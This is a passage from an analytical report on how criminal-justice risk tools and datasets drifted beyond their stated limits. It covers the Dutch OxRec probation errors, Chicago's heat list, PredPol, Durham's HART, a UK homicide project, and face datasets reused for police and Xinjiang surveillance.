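Using OxRec on suspects went furthest beyond the evidence. The Swedish sample consisted of released prisoners, and everyone in the Dutch sample had at least one conviction, but officers also scored suspects whom no court had yet convicted. An internal note, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), gives pre-trial detention as an example of a decision that probation advice influences. This comes close to the use the 2016 paper called unjustified. But nobody has shown that a court detained a particular suspect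 because of an OxRec score.

### Three mistakes in the software

The inspectorate compared the service's program code with the published formulas and found three mistakes. All had been there since 2018.

The most serious error was that the programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. For someone whose coefficients add up to zero, the published Dutch formulas put the two-year risk of any new offence at about 54% after prison and about 43% otherwise. The software reversed these figures. Since "high" risk of general reoffending starts at 50%, it would label the former prisoner "medium" and the non-prisoner "high", instead of the reverse.

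The software also wrongly treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, it then applied the formula for prisoners to them, which was the right one.

The third mistake was a wrong number. In the formula for general reoffending, the coefficient for drug misuse should have been 0.571, but the software had 0.512. An invented example shows how this could matter. Suppose a person without a drug problem has a 19% risk, so S is 0.81, and compare someone who is identical except for a drug problem:

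| | Coefficient b | exp(b) | Risk = 1 − 0.81^exp(b) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 0.571 | 1.770 | 31.1% | Medium |
| Service's software | 0.512 | 1.669 | 29.6% | Low |

The example is illustrative. It uses 19% because that puts the results on either side of the 30% line. The real Dutch formula for prisoners multiplies the coefficients by 0.8604, which makes the gap slightly smaller. An error of one or two percentage points would not change the label for most people.

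Another problem was that Dutch probation officers used a broader definition of employment than the original data. In that data, a person had a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas the officers also counted voluntary work and looking after children. A coefficient estimated under the first definition may be wrong under the second.

The validation didn't catch the programming mistakes because the developers had run the formula in their own statistical software, on research data, and the mistakes arose when the service built it into its case system. A few test cases with known answers would have exposed the swap, but the inspectorate found that the service's software testing was inadequate. The service also uses three North American questionnaires for male sex offenders. The inspectorate found no mistakes in how the software calculated their individual scores, but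 the service had no evidence that anyone had validated two of them on a Dutch population.

### Fazel's reply, and how many scores were wrong

NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) quotes an email from Seena Fazel, OxRec's lead developer, who blamed the faulty predictions on the local software and said the original developers had not been involved in it. This is a good answer to the three programming mistakes, but it does not cover the missing items or the Swedish weights, which were part of the Dutch formulas that he and his colleagues had published. Fazel also rejected the claim that OxRec "relies" on old Swedish data, since his team had adapted the model for the Netherlands. The team had adapted the overall level of risk, but the inspectorate is right that the weights still came from the Swedish data.

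They also disagreed about the size of the errors. To measure it, the inspectorate ran every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, through both the intended formula and the service's version. It published these results, which include the effect of the two missing items:

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Label too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
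| Label too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

Fazel told NL Times that the inspectorate had overstated the problem. His team had simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. That agrees with the inspectorate's averages for violent reoffending but is far below those for general reoffending. In his quoted remarks, he didn't say which outcome he meant, or whether overestimates and underestimates could cancel out in his average. If they could, his figure is closer to the inspectorate's results for general reoffending, where 75% of the simulated scores were too low and the rest too high, for an average net underestimate of about two points.

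Fazel's stronger argument is that the inspectorate's simulation counted each combination of answers once, however rare it is. A yes-or-no item such as severe mental illness is therefore "yes" in half of the combinations, although only 3% of the Swedish prisoners had such an illness and Fazel expects no higher rate in comparable groups. Under the published formulas, this omission affects the violent scores.

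Because of equal counting, overestimates in the general scores may also have been much more common among real cases than in the simulation. The swap made risk look too low for people who had served six months or more, and three of the questionnaire's four options for time in custody fall in that range. But only about 22% of the former prisoners in the Dutch validation sample had served that long. The swap made risk look too high for non-prisoners, who were 41% of the whole sample.

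The simulation was a sensible way to find the full range of errors, and some general scores were off by more than 15 points. It found the wrong general label for 21% of possible combinations, but that doesn't mean 21% of the roughly 44,000 yearly assessments had the wrong label. Recalculating the scores from the answers officers have entered since 2018 would give a better estimate.

### "As reliable as flipping a coin"

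An error in a score matters less if officers treat the score sceptically. The service had adopted OxRec to keep officers from relying too much on gut feeling, and cited research in which judgement combined with a tool did better than judgement alone. In its training materials, it told officers that the score supported rather than replaced their judgement, and that they could depart from the score if they gave reasons.

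Other training was less balanced. According to the inspectorate, staff heard in an internal podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as flipping a coin. OxRec's Dutch AUC of 0.68 is closer to the 0.5 of a coin flip than to the 1 of perfect ranking. The podcast's advice for officers who thought "medium" when the tool showed "low" was to check whether the percentage was only a point or two from the line, and to adjust their professional judgement accordingly. Even an error as small as the one in the drug example could affect the judgement of an officer who followed this advice.

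The software showed the score and then immediately asked for the officer's final judgement. The inspectorate saw a risk of anchoring and automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In 2023 and 2024, officers' judgements matched the OxRec label in 78% of cases. Officers might have reached many of the same conclusions without the tool, so this figure doesn't measure how often they deferred to it.

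Other evidence suggests that the score did influence officers' judgements. Researchers at VU Amsterdam had found that the score and criminal history had the most influence on officers' final judgements of risk, and that the score was the strongest factor for violence, though the researchers did not consider it decisive. The inspectorate interviewed only five officers, who said that they gave the score as much weight as their own assessment, that they had to think and explain less because of it, and that it sometimes settled doubtful cases. Some also stressed that they still had to justify their conclusions in full and could disagree with the tool.

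The inspectorate also found references to OxRec in 97 published court rulings, all concerning general reoffending, where the errors were larger. Only some Dutch rulings are published online, so the true number is probably higher.

### A warning in 2020 and a pause in 2026

Years earlier, Gijs van Dijck, a law professor at Maastricht University, had advised ending the use of OxRec for the time being. According to Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec*, he examined the published research behind the tool and concluded that using it meant accepting wide margins of error. He also warned that it could put people of particular origins at a disadvantage in criminal cases. He said nobody had ruled out ethnic profiling, but did not claim to have proved it.

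He was concerned about the neighbourhood score. Some districts have many residents with a migration background, so an address can partly stand in for ethnicity even if the questionnaire has no question about it. In a reply co-written with Fazel, the service said that the Dutch version had no question about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted probability by only 0–2% on average. The minister told parliament that the score selected people by socio-economic status, not by origin.

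The inspectorate found that neither answer explained why the neighbourhood score could not stand in for ethnicity. The service's figure also weakens the case for keeping the score, because an item that barely changes the result can't add much accuracy. Under the Dutch human rights institute's standards, both neighbourhood and income are likely stand-ins for race or nationality. Under the same standards, an agency may use them only under strict conditions, which include showing that they substantially improve the tool. The service had not tested OxRec without them. In the five years after Van Dijck's article, it took no steps to measure, prevent or reduce possible discrimination.

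The inspectorate could find the programming mistakes because it had access to the code and a public formula to check it against. Van Dijck could not have found them in published research. The inspectorate told the service's leaders about its first findings in July 2025, and the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. Officers continued to use OxRec until 12 February 2026, when the report came out and the service paused it. Preparing a responsible pause had taken time, according to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Officers kept using their structured questionnaire to estimate the risk of reoffending, and colleagues were to check their advice.

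The ministry regretted the wrong labels but said that nobody could now establish whether they had changed any advice, let alone any sentence. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether there were known cases of people demonstrably punished more heavily because of the algorithm. In March the state secretary answered no, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), and referred back to the ministry's explanation. The answer offers little reassurance, because the government had already said that such cases could not be reconstructed.

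The service intends to bring OxRec back once it has made the improvements. By 16 February the Algorithm Register listed the tool as "in development" and its Dutch validation as being repeated. The service is also investigating the neighbourhood and income items, which the state secretary said it would remove only if they led to unjustified distinctions between people. The government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026, but no announcement of a restart had been found by early December.

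## How did policing experiments become standing police practice?

After adopting the OxRec tool, the Dutch probation service used it in every advisory report. Chicago's police began with a pilot list of 426 people in 2013. By 2017 the department held risk scores for about 398,000 people, and any officer could look them up.

### From research on gunshot victims to a police list

The idea behind the list came from Andrew Papachristos, a sociologist who studies how shootings spread among people who know each other. In *Network exposure and homicide victimization in an African American community*, Papachristos and Wildeman (2014) used police records to link 3,718 high-risk people who had committed offences together. One connected part of this network accounted for 41% of the community's gun homicides. According to *Violence Is Contagious*, Berman's (2021) interview with Papachristos, he and two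 co-authors found that in Boston, each step away from a gunshot victim in their network lowered a person's odds of being shot by about 25%.

These studies are about victims, so they suggest whom an outreach worker should try to reach after a shooting but don't show who will commit the next one.

A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology, led by Miles Wernick, used federal grant money to turn the idea into a model. The first version, finished in August 2012, estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from two counts of links to earlier victims. Suppose police arrest Adam with Ben, and Ben with Carl. Adam has a first-degree link to a victim if Ben is later killed, and a second-degree link if Carl is. The model added up each person's links over five years and gave recent ones more weight. It used a quadratic curve, so each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the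 one before. For people with many links, the curve gave risks thousands of times the general public's. The team didn't trust such figures and capped the score at "500+".

In *Predictions put into practice* (2016), Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood followed what the police did next. The department planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each of its 22 districts, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. Headquarters staff then revised the selection using intelligence of their own, and on 26 March 2013 they sent district commanders the Strategic Subjects List of 426 people.

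The department called the people on the list "persons of interest" and told commanders to act, but gave them little idea how. Most commanders told officers to make contact, either by visiting people at home or by stopping to talk when they noticed them. Only one district sent someone from a support organisation with the police to warn people that they were in danger. Although the list came from a model of who might be killed, senior officers advised some commanders to stop arresting listed people for minor offences and find ways to detain them for longer.

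### What RAND found, and the police reply

Saunders and colleagues at RAND, the research organisation behind the 1982 sentencing scale, wanted to put people on the list at random, but the department refused. So the researchers drew a comparison group from 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but weren't on the list. They weighted this group to resemble the listed people in age, arrests, contact with police and other respects. The listed people still had somewhat higher risk scores, so the researchers also adjusted for that difference.

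Over the following year, the list made no detectable difference to whether someone was killed or shot. Three of the 426 people on it died by homicide, a rate of 0.7%. That was about twice the rate among the unlisted people with links and 233 times that of an average resident, so the model had identified people at unusually high risk. But more than 99% of the city's 405 homicide victims were not on the list.

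The city's homicides fell by about four a month when the list came out, but the decline had already begun. The researchers found a similar drop when they tested each of the six previous months as the list's start date.

The one clear difference was that listed people were 2.88 times as likely as the matched comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. Only nine listed people and five in the comparison group were arrested, so the estimate is very uncertain, and its standard error gives a 95% range of roughly 1.2 to 6.7. Officers also had more contact with listed people, but this did not explain the extra arrests. The department told the researchers that when a shooting happened, police looked at people on the list as possible suspects. If so, the list may have helped officers solve some shootings, though nothing indicates that it prevented any. Saunders and colleagues thought it unlikely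 that the list had provoked more violence, but they couldn't rule it out.

This was a weak test of whether prediction can reduce violence, because the programme was barely carried out. In more than two-thirds of the presentations that the researchers watched at management meetings, commanders did not mention the list. Hollywood told The Verge that the department was running as many as 11 violence-reduction efforts at the time, and "the list just got lost".

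The Chicago Police Department replied on 17 August 2016 in *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review*. It correctly pointed out that RAND had evaluated the use of the list, not the accuracy of the model. It also said that Version 1 was obsolete and that officers now used Version 5. The department described the new version as "more than 3 times as accurate" and said it relied on a person's own recent history, such as being shot or arrested for violence, instead of on the person's associates. It added that every district now made "custom notifications", home visits in which police and community members warned people of their risk and offered help.

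The reply was a fair objection to using RAND's results against the 2016 programme, but it offered no independent evidence that the new programme worked. The city's inspector general later found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated Versions 2 to 5. Wernick's team did report that 29% of the 400 highest scorers became involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is far better than Version 1's results, though it counts shooters and survivors as well as people killed. But this is evidence only that the scores could find people at risk. RAND had mainly found that being on the list made no difference to whether people were killed or shot, and a more accurate score would not by itself give officers a way to protect them.

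### Papachristos objects

At first the research and the list seemed to complement each other. In February 2015 Harvard Pop Center's *Chicago police use Papachristos' theories to target those at highest risk* reported that police were making lists based on Papachristos's work and that some people on them were being offered social services. He had already expressed doubts to *Harper's* magazine, in remarks quoted by Upturn's *In 3 years, Chicago police have tripled their use of a secret*. Police know what to do about a dangerous street corner, he said, but with a high-risk group of people "it's not clear exactly how to interpret that for policing".

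He went further in a July 2016 opinion piece for the *Chicago Tribune*, arguing that the department had to choose whether to treat the people on its list as offenders or as potential victims. He thought the real promise of such data lay "not with policing, but within a broader public health approach" (quoted in Posadas, 2017, *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*). After RAND's study appeared, he called on the police to publish how people got onto the list and what happened to them (Bryan, *CPD's 'Heat List' Should Be More Transparent, Police Researcher Says*). In 2017 he distanced himself from the programme in the *Chicago Sun-Times*, which noted that his work identified potential victims and did not predict who would shoot someone.

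In *Policing the Connected World*, a guide published by the US Justice Department, Papachristos and Sierra-Arévalo (2018) encouraged police to use network research with community partners, and warned that the same information could be "misused to unfairly target individuals".

Papachristos's objections are not a clear caveat by this report's test, because he had not built the model and his published warnings came after the pilot had started. They do apply to the department's conduct from July 2016 onwards, when he was publicly asking it to change course even though it credited him as the scholar who inspired its work. The clearest earlier limit was that Version 1 estimated the risk of being killed, and nobody had shown that it could identify killers.

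Later versions gave each person a single score for the risk of being "party to violence", as either the victim or the offender in a shooting. An officer could not tell from a high score whether the person needed protection or investigation. According to The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017), Wernick's team was supposed to concentrate on victims because predicting offenders seemed uncomfortably close to the film *Minority Report*. The article also reported that police had used the scores many times to guide large roundups. In one drug and gang raid in May 2016, 117 of the 140 people arrested were on the list.

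### How 426 people became 398,000

The *Sun-Times* obtained the scores, without names, after a legal fight. In May, *Police Assign 'Heat Score' To 398,000 People To Track Violence* (Ali, 2017) described them as the larger database from which the police drew their list. The rise from 426 people to 398,684 therefore compares two different groups, those the department had chosen for attention and everyone with a score. RAND's data on the pilot had already included the model's scores in a file of 873,281 people with arrest records. The number of people the police acted on did grow, reaching about 1,400 by 2016, as did the number whose scores any officer could see.

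The department's threshold made the list hard to use. A police spokesman said people came "on our radar" at a score of 250, but Posadas counted 287,404 people above that level, in a city with about 12,000 officers. Most of the variation in scores came from age. The New York Times estimated that a score fell by about 40 points for each decade of life, and nobody over 30 was in the top category.

The scores did contain information about risk. More than a third of the people with the maximum score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016. But The New York Times found that the 1,400 highest scorers accounted for less than 20% of the violence, although the police superintendent, Eddie Johnson, had said that about 1,400 people were responsible for much of it.

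### What the inspector general found

The city's inspector general reviewed the last two versions in January 2020, in the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The department had received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop six versions. By the time of the review the scores had several official uses:

- They helped staff choose people for custom notifications. Someone who had received one could face harsher charges if arrested again.
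- District commanders could count a score as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders.
- They were one of four technical parts of the department's strategy against gangs.
- From March 2015, officers mentioned them in arrest reports, where other agencies could read them.

Several senior officers told the inspector general that the scores were meant only for custom notifications, but the department's written orders contradicted them. The department's only training material for commanders dated from Version 3 and described inputs that Version 5 no longer used. Two commanders knew of no formal training. One commander estimated that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer believed that all of them were. In fact, 16.3% were confirmed gang members.

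The scores were also out of date. Posadas had reported in 2017 that they were recalculated daily, but the inspector general found no update between August 2016 and January 2019. A man shot in 2017 would have had the same score in 2018 as before the shooting, even though being shot was one of the model's most important inputs.

Papachristos's research had been about how to find the next victim, but the department's model left some victims out. It scored only people arrested in the previous four years, because the department had no identification number for victims who had never been arrested. Someone arrested for a minor, non-violent offence could therefore have a score even though a gunshot victim with no arrests could not.

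The department had signed an agreement in July 2015 to share the scores with the county sheriff, and it sometimes sent them to prosecutors and the mayor's office, although senior staff said that no outside agency could see them. Staff at the outside agencies said they had received no guidance on how to use the scores. Arrests that never led to a conviction raised people's scores, so someone acquitted in court could still be treated as more dangerous because of the arrest.

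The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after the grant period ended. It had no plan to pay for the model without federal money, and it had never obtained the algorithm from the university. The inspector general's report came out after the decision. A lack of money and planning therefore explains the end of the list at least as well as six years of criticism does.

### PredPol: academics who sold their model

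The academics behind PredPol wanted police to use their research and founded a company to sell the software, which predicted where crime would happen, not who would be involved. None of their caveats ruled out using it for routine patrols, so PredPol is not a case of drift. It is a useful comparison because the same people developed the model, tested it and stood to gain from the result.

They borrowed their method from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. A burglary can have a similar effect, since burglars often return to the same street. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided a city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and gave each box n an expected rate of crime at time t:

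rate = μₙ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θω × exp(−ω × days since the crime)

The first part, μₙ, is the box's steady background rate, estimated from the previous 365 days. The second part adds a rise for each recent crime. θ is the average number of "aftershock" crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades.

In an invented example, a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. One day after a burglary, the extra risk is 0.3 × 0.1 × exp(−0.1), or about 0.027. Adding this to the background rate gives a total of 0.047, more than double the rate before the burglary. The total falls to about 0.031 after ten days and is almost back to 0.02 after a month.

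Nobody can observe which crimes are aftershocks, so the software estimated this. It started with guessed values for μ, θ and ω and used them to calculate the probability that each crime came from the background or from an earlier crime. It then used those probabilities to improve its estimates of μ, θ and ω, and repeated both steps until the values settled. Each morning it ranked the boxes and gave officers a map of the top 20.

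The researchers first compared the software with police crime analysts on days when officers did not patrol the boxes being tested. This table gives the share of crimes that fell inside the chosen boxes:

| Police area | Software | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% |

The software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did, using boxes that covered about 1% of the land or less. More than 90% of crimes still happened outside those boxes.

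The field trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. On each of 510 days, officers received either the software's map or an analyst's, chosen at random, and didn't know that there were two kinds. Mohler and colleagues reported that software-guided patrols reduced crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes per division per week, and projected that this would save Los Angeles about $17 million a year. They found no significant effect from analyst-guided patrols.

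The 7.4% figure compares days of average patrolling in the software's boxes with an estimate for days with no such patrols, not with the analysts' days. The researchers obtained it by relating daily crime to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. They had randomised the maps but not the minutes. Officers patrolled the boxes when they had time between calls, and they probably had more time on days with little crime. Part of the apparent effect could therefore come from low crime allowing more patrolling.

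A comparison that keeps the randomisation gives a less impressive result. According to the paper, the Foothill division had 346 crimes on 62 days with the software's maps and 347 on 62 days with the analysts' maps. In North Hollywood, the daily averages were about 8.7 and 8.9, respectively. The estimated effect per minute of patrol was about twice as large for the software, but the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error. The trial gives good evidence that the software chose better boxes than the analysts did, but little evidence that its maps led to less crime than theirs.

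Two of the seven authors, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol, and three more, Martin Short, Andrea Bertozzi and George Tita, were on its board of advisors. The other two worked for the police forces in the trial. The authors disclosed the company roles in the acknowledgements. None of the seven could assess the results as an outsider, though that does not make the results wrong. Saunders and colleagues cited another trial of block-level prediction, by Hunt and colleagues (2014), which found no reduction in property crime compared with ordinary hotspot policing.

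Los Angeles kept using PredPol for years after the trial. In March 2019 the inspector general for the city's police commission reviewed the programme and could not establish whether it had reduced crime, partly because the records of officers' time in the boxes were unreliable. The department dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing the financial strain of the pandemic.

In 2023, journalists Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup checked the software's accuracy by comparing 23,631 predictions it made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 with the crimes reported there. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below 0.5%. This rate isn't comparable to the 4.7% in Los Angeles, because The Markup counted the share of boxes that had a crime, while Mohler and colleagues counted the share of crimes that fell in a box. By The Markup's measure, the software's rate in the Southwest division would have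 been about 1%, from 46 crimes in some 4,700 boxes. Plainfield's result was poor, but the trial's figures had already implied that an officer sent to a box would usually find no crime.

### HART: an experiment on people in custody

Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, was more open about its model being experimental. It developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with researchers at the University of Cambridge to help custody officers decide what should happen to people after arrest. HART was a random forest, a model that combined the votes of 509 decision trees. The researchers trained it on about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012.

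The model predicted whether a person would commit a serious new offence ("high risk"), a less serious one ("moderate") or none ("low") in the next two years. A moderate forecast could make someone eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that let people avoid prosecution if they completed a four-month contract. A wrong "high" forecast could therefore deny someone the chance to avoid a criminal record, even though officers still made the decision.

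In *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018), Marion Oswald, Jamie Grace, Sheena Urwin and Geoffrey Barnes asked how a police force could lawfully use a tool like HART before anyone knew whether it worked. Urwin was a senior member of Durham's police staff and Barnes had built the model, so they were partly assessing their own project. The paper reported that HART put about 63% of people in the right category when tested on later cases, from 2013.

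Oswald and her co-authors based their answer on proportionality, a test that British courts apply when a public body interferes with someone's rights. The body must have a legitimate aim, and its measure must be rationally connected to that aim and no more intrusive than necessary. The benefit must also justify the harm. An untested tool has trouble meeting this last requirement because its benefit is still unknown. They suggested a provisional version of the test, called "experimental" proportionality. A force could use an unproven model for a limited time and under controls if it had good reason to expect a benefit. When that time ended, the force would have to weigh the benefit against the harm again, using the results.

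The proposal is attractive because a force must show officers some forecasts to learn how they respond. But the people in custody have not volunteered, and the model's mistakes will harm some of them before anyone knows whether it helps. The second judgement makes this defensible, but a department can easily replace the tested version with a new one and never reach that judgement, as happened in Chicago.

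Durham had stopped using HART by 2021. The force explained that it took too many resources to keep the model refreshed and to meet the legal and ethical standards for overseeing it. Durham ended its program more carefully than Chicago did, because it accepted that it should not run the model without proper upkeep. But it based the decision on the resources HART required, while the test was meant to determine whether the benefits to the public outweighed the harm to people in custody.

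### A homicide model described as research only

In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a British project to predict who might kill. The Ministry of Justice had renamed it from the "Homicide Prediction Project" to "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". The project used records from the ministry, the Home Office and police forces, including Greater Manchester Police, to look for characteristics that raise the risk of homicide.

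The ministry replied that the project was for research only and used existing data on people with at least one conviction. It said the work would help it understand the risk that people on probation would commit serious violence, and it promised to publish a report. Statewatch disputed part of this account, arguing from the documents that the shared data also covered people without convictions, including victims, and sensitive matters such as self-harm and mental health.

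That privacy dispute matters whether or not anyone ever uses the model, but it is not evidence of drift. The ministry had stated a limit, and neither the documents nor the ministry's critics provided an example of a person whose sentence, supervision or treatment by police had depended on a homicide score.

The project's later name suggests how its findings could reach real decisions. Probation officers in England and Wales already use an official assessment system, OASys, to inform sentencing reports and supervision. If the ministry added predictors from the homicide research to OASys, the research would affect people's lives even if no officer saw a homicide score. This change could be legitimate if the ministry announced it and tested the revised system first, but the description "research only" would no longer be accurate.

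## How did academic face datasets and code end up in police searches?

The makers of academic face datasets often let anyone download them, whereas the British ministry kept its homicide data inside government and could know who was using it. In 2016 Microsoft researchers posted about ten million photographs of faces for non-commercial research. By 2019, companies that supplied equipment to officials in China's Xinjiang region had published research based on those photographs.

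### How a face becomes a list of numbers

A face recognition program first finds the face in a photograph, then usually crops and rotates the image so that features such as the eyes sit in roughly the same place each time. A neural network then turns the image into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Most of these numbers don't correspond to anything a person could name, such as the width of a nose. They are useful because two photographs of the same person should produce similar lists.

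Clearview AI, a New York company, offers face searches to the police. Its lawyer described how they work in a letter to a committee of Congress (Ekeland, 2020). The company's network uses 512 points on the photograph an officer submits to create a vector. The software compares this vector with those of photographs already collected from the public web, and shows the officer the most similar photographs with links to the pages they came from. It doesn't name anyone, so the officer has to use those pages to work out who the person is.

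A common way to compare two vectors, a and b, is to calculate their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the police photograph gave (0.6, 0.8). Adam's vector in the database is (0.8, 0.6) and Ben's is (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for Adam and 0.6 for Ben. With a threshold of 0.9, the program returns only Adam. It would return Adam even if the photograph that gave (0.6, 0.8) showed a third man who wasn't in the database, because there is always a closest face and the threshold only determines how close it has to be.

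Training software uses photographs labelled by person to adjust the network's weights, so that the vectors it produces are close together for pictures of the same person and far apart for pictures of different people. This takes a great many labelled photographs, which are expensive to collect, so a free dataset is valuable.

A trained network also works on people who weren't in the training photographs. Developers can therefore share the weights and code without the photographs, and a company can add its own database of faces to make a search tool.

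### Three datasets and their stated limits

Much of the evidence about where such data went concerns three datasets. Two consist of face photographs, and the third, DukeMTMC, is video for testing software that tracks people from one camera to another.

| | Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2007 | 2016 | 2016 |
| Contents | Faces from Yahoo News | About 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people | Video of people on Duke University's campus |
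| Stated purpose | Studying face verification | Face recognition research | Testing multi-camera tracking |
| Limit on use | None until a disclaimer in autumn 2019 | Non-commercial research only | No commercial use |
| Withdrawn | No | April 2019 | April 2019 |

LFW tests whether a program can tell if two photographs show the same person. When it came out, its creators emphasised its diversity, because earlier datasets mostly used laboratory photographs. Programs did poorly on it at first, but as they improved, companies began to advertise their scores. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) found four that did so, including Oz Forensics, which advertised 99.87% accuracy, and IntelliVision, which advertised 99.6% on LFW.

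Such a score is a poor guide to accuracy in a police search, which compares one face with a whole database. If a program wrongly accepts 0.4% of pairs that show different people, comparing a suspect with a million strangers at the same threshold would produce about 4,000 false matches. A search tool would use a much stricter threshold, but it would then miss more true matches, and a buyer can't tell from the LFW figure how many.

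LFW's creators added their disclaimer 12 years after releasing the dataset. They wrote that nobody should use LFW to "conclude that an algorithm is suitable for any commercial purpose", and pointed out that it lacked diversity in demographic groups, pose, lighting and resolution. On the dataset's home page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, they explain that they published it to help researchers, not "to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment". The caveat is clear, but it came too late for a company that had advertised its score in 2018. Peng and his co-authors weren't sure that the creators even meant to discourage advertising. They also thought companies were unlikely to train products on LFW, because it is small. A high score is more likely to do harm by making a seller or a police buyer overconfident.

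From early on, the licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed use only for "the limited purpose of conducting non-commercial research" and prohibited sharing the dataset or anything derived from it. But according to the paper that introduced the dataset, recognising celebrities "could be directly applied to a wide range of real scenarios". Many of the "celebrities" were fairly ordinary people, and Microsoft had collected their pictures without asking.

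The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, a reprinted Financial Times report, lists IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba, Nvidia, Hitachi, SenseTime and Megvii among the dataset's users. SenseTime and Megvii supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where the Chinese state has subjected Uyghurs and other Muslims to intense surveillance. The list comes from citations in research papers, so it shows that these companies' researchers used the photographs, but not that the companies used the results in products. A company researcher could arguably publish a paper without breaking the licence.

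DukeMTMC is a weaker case of drift, even though its subjects had at least as much reason to object. Peng and colleagues report that its creators designed their performance measures for applications such as "sports, security, or surveillance". A surveillance company that tested tracking software on it was therefore using it roughly as intended. The licence ruled out commercial use, but a police force or an army isn't commercial and could have used the data within its terms. *Munich Security Conference*, a page from a project that traces the use of such datasets, reports that China's National University of Defense Technology used the MS-Celeb and Duke data for research, as did surveillance companies including Hikvision and CloudWalk.

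Adam Harvey, a researcher in Berlin, had uncovered much of this use, and both datasets were taken down after he and a colleague, Jules LaPlace, published their findings. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had removed its dataset "because the research challenge is over". It also said the site "was intended for academic purposes" and had been run by an employee who had since left, according to Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in Duke's student newspaper. He acknowledged that the team had broken the terms of its ethics approval by filming outdoors instead of indoors and releasing the data without protections.

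Neither Microsoft nor the Duke team asked people to stop using copies they already had. The Duke apology didn't appear on the dataset's website, which went offline. The official copies of both licences disappeared with the websites, so someone who found the data elsewhere would have had trouble learning what its makers allowed.

### What researchers did with the data afterwards

Peng and colleagues wanted to know whether taking the datasets down had worked. They listed 54 datasets of faces and people, then chose LFW, the most cited, along with MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, the two most cited of those their creators had withdrawn. They found 7,732 papers that cited LFW or a known derivative, 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M and 1,393 for DukeMTMC. Peng read a sample of 946 papers and recorded which had used the data and in what form.

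The withdrawn datasets turned up many times in papers from 2020, the year after they came down:

| Form used in the sampled papers from 2020 | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derivative dataset | 72 | 17 |
| Pre-trained model | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

The sample for these two datasets covered a fifth of the papers, so the full collection probably contains about 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in that year. Of the 73 Duke uses in the sample, 63 involved a single derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID. Its makers had cut out images of individual people from the original video and kept the derivative available for download after the original was gone. An earlier post by the same team, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, counted at least 135 papers published after June 2019 that used the Duke data, many of them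 at the field's most prestigious conferences.

These counts don't show that 135 teams ignored a warning, because a paper published in 2020 might describe work from 2018, and some researchers may never have heard about the withdrawal. Others did know about it. One Reddit user mentioned the privacy investigation and then asked where else to download the data. The counts are also minimums, because the researchers who compiled them had no complete list of derivatives. They cover only published research, so they don't measure how often a company or a police force used the data without writing a paper about it.

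The trained models matter most for police use because they can recognise faces straight away. Peng and colleagues found 21 online repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and only three repeated the restriction to non-commercial use. Nine carried a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use, and nine had no licence. A developer who downloaded a model from one of these 18 would have seen no sign of Microsoft's restriction. The models' makers may have believed that a limit on photographs doesn't apply to a model trained on them, a question that lawyers hadn't settled and Microsoft's licence didn't clearly address.

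### What patents add

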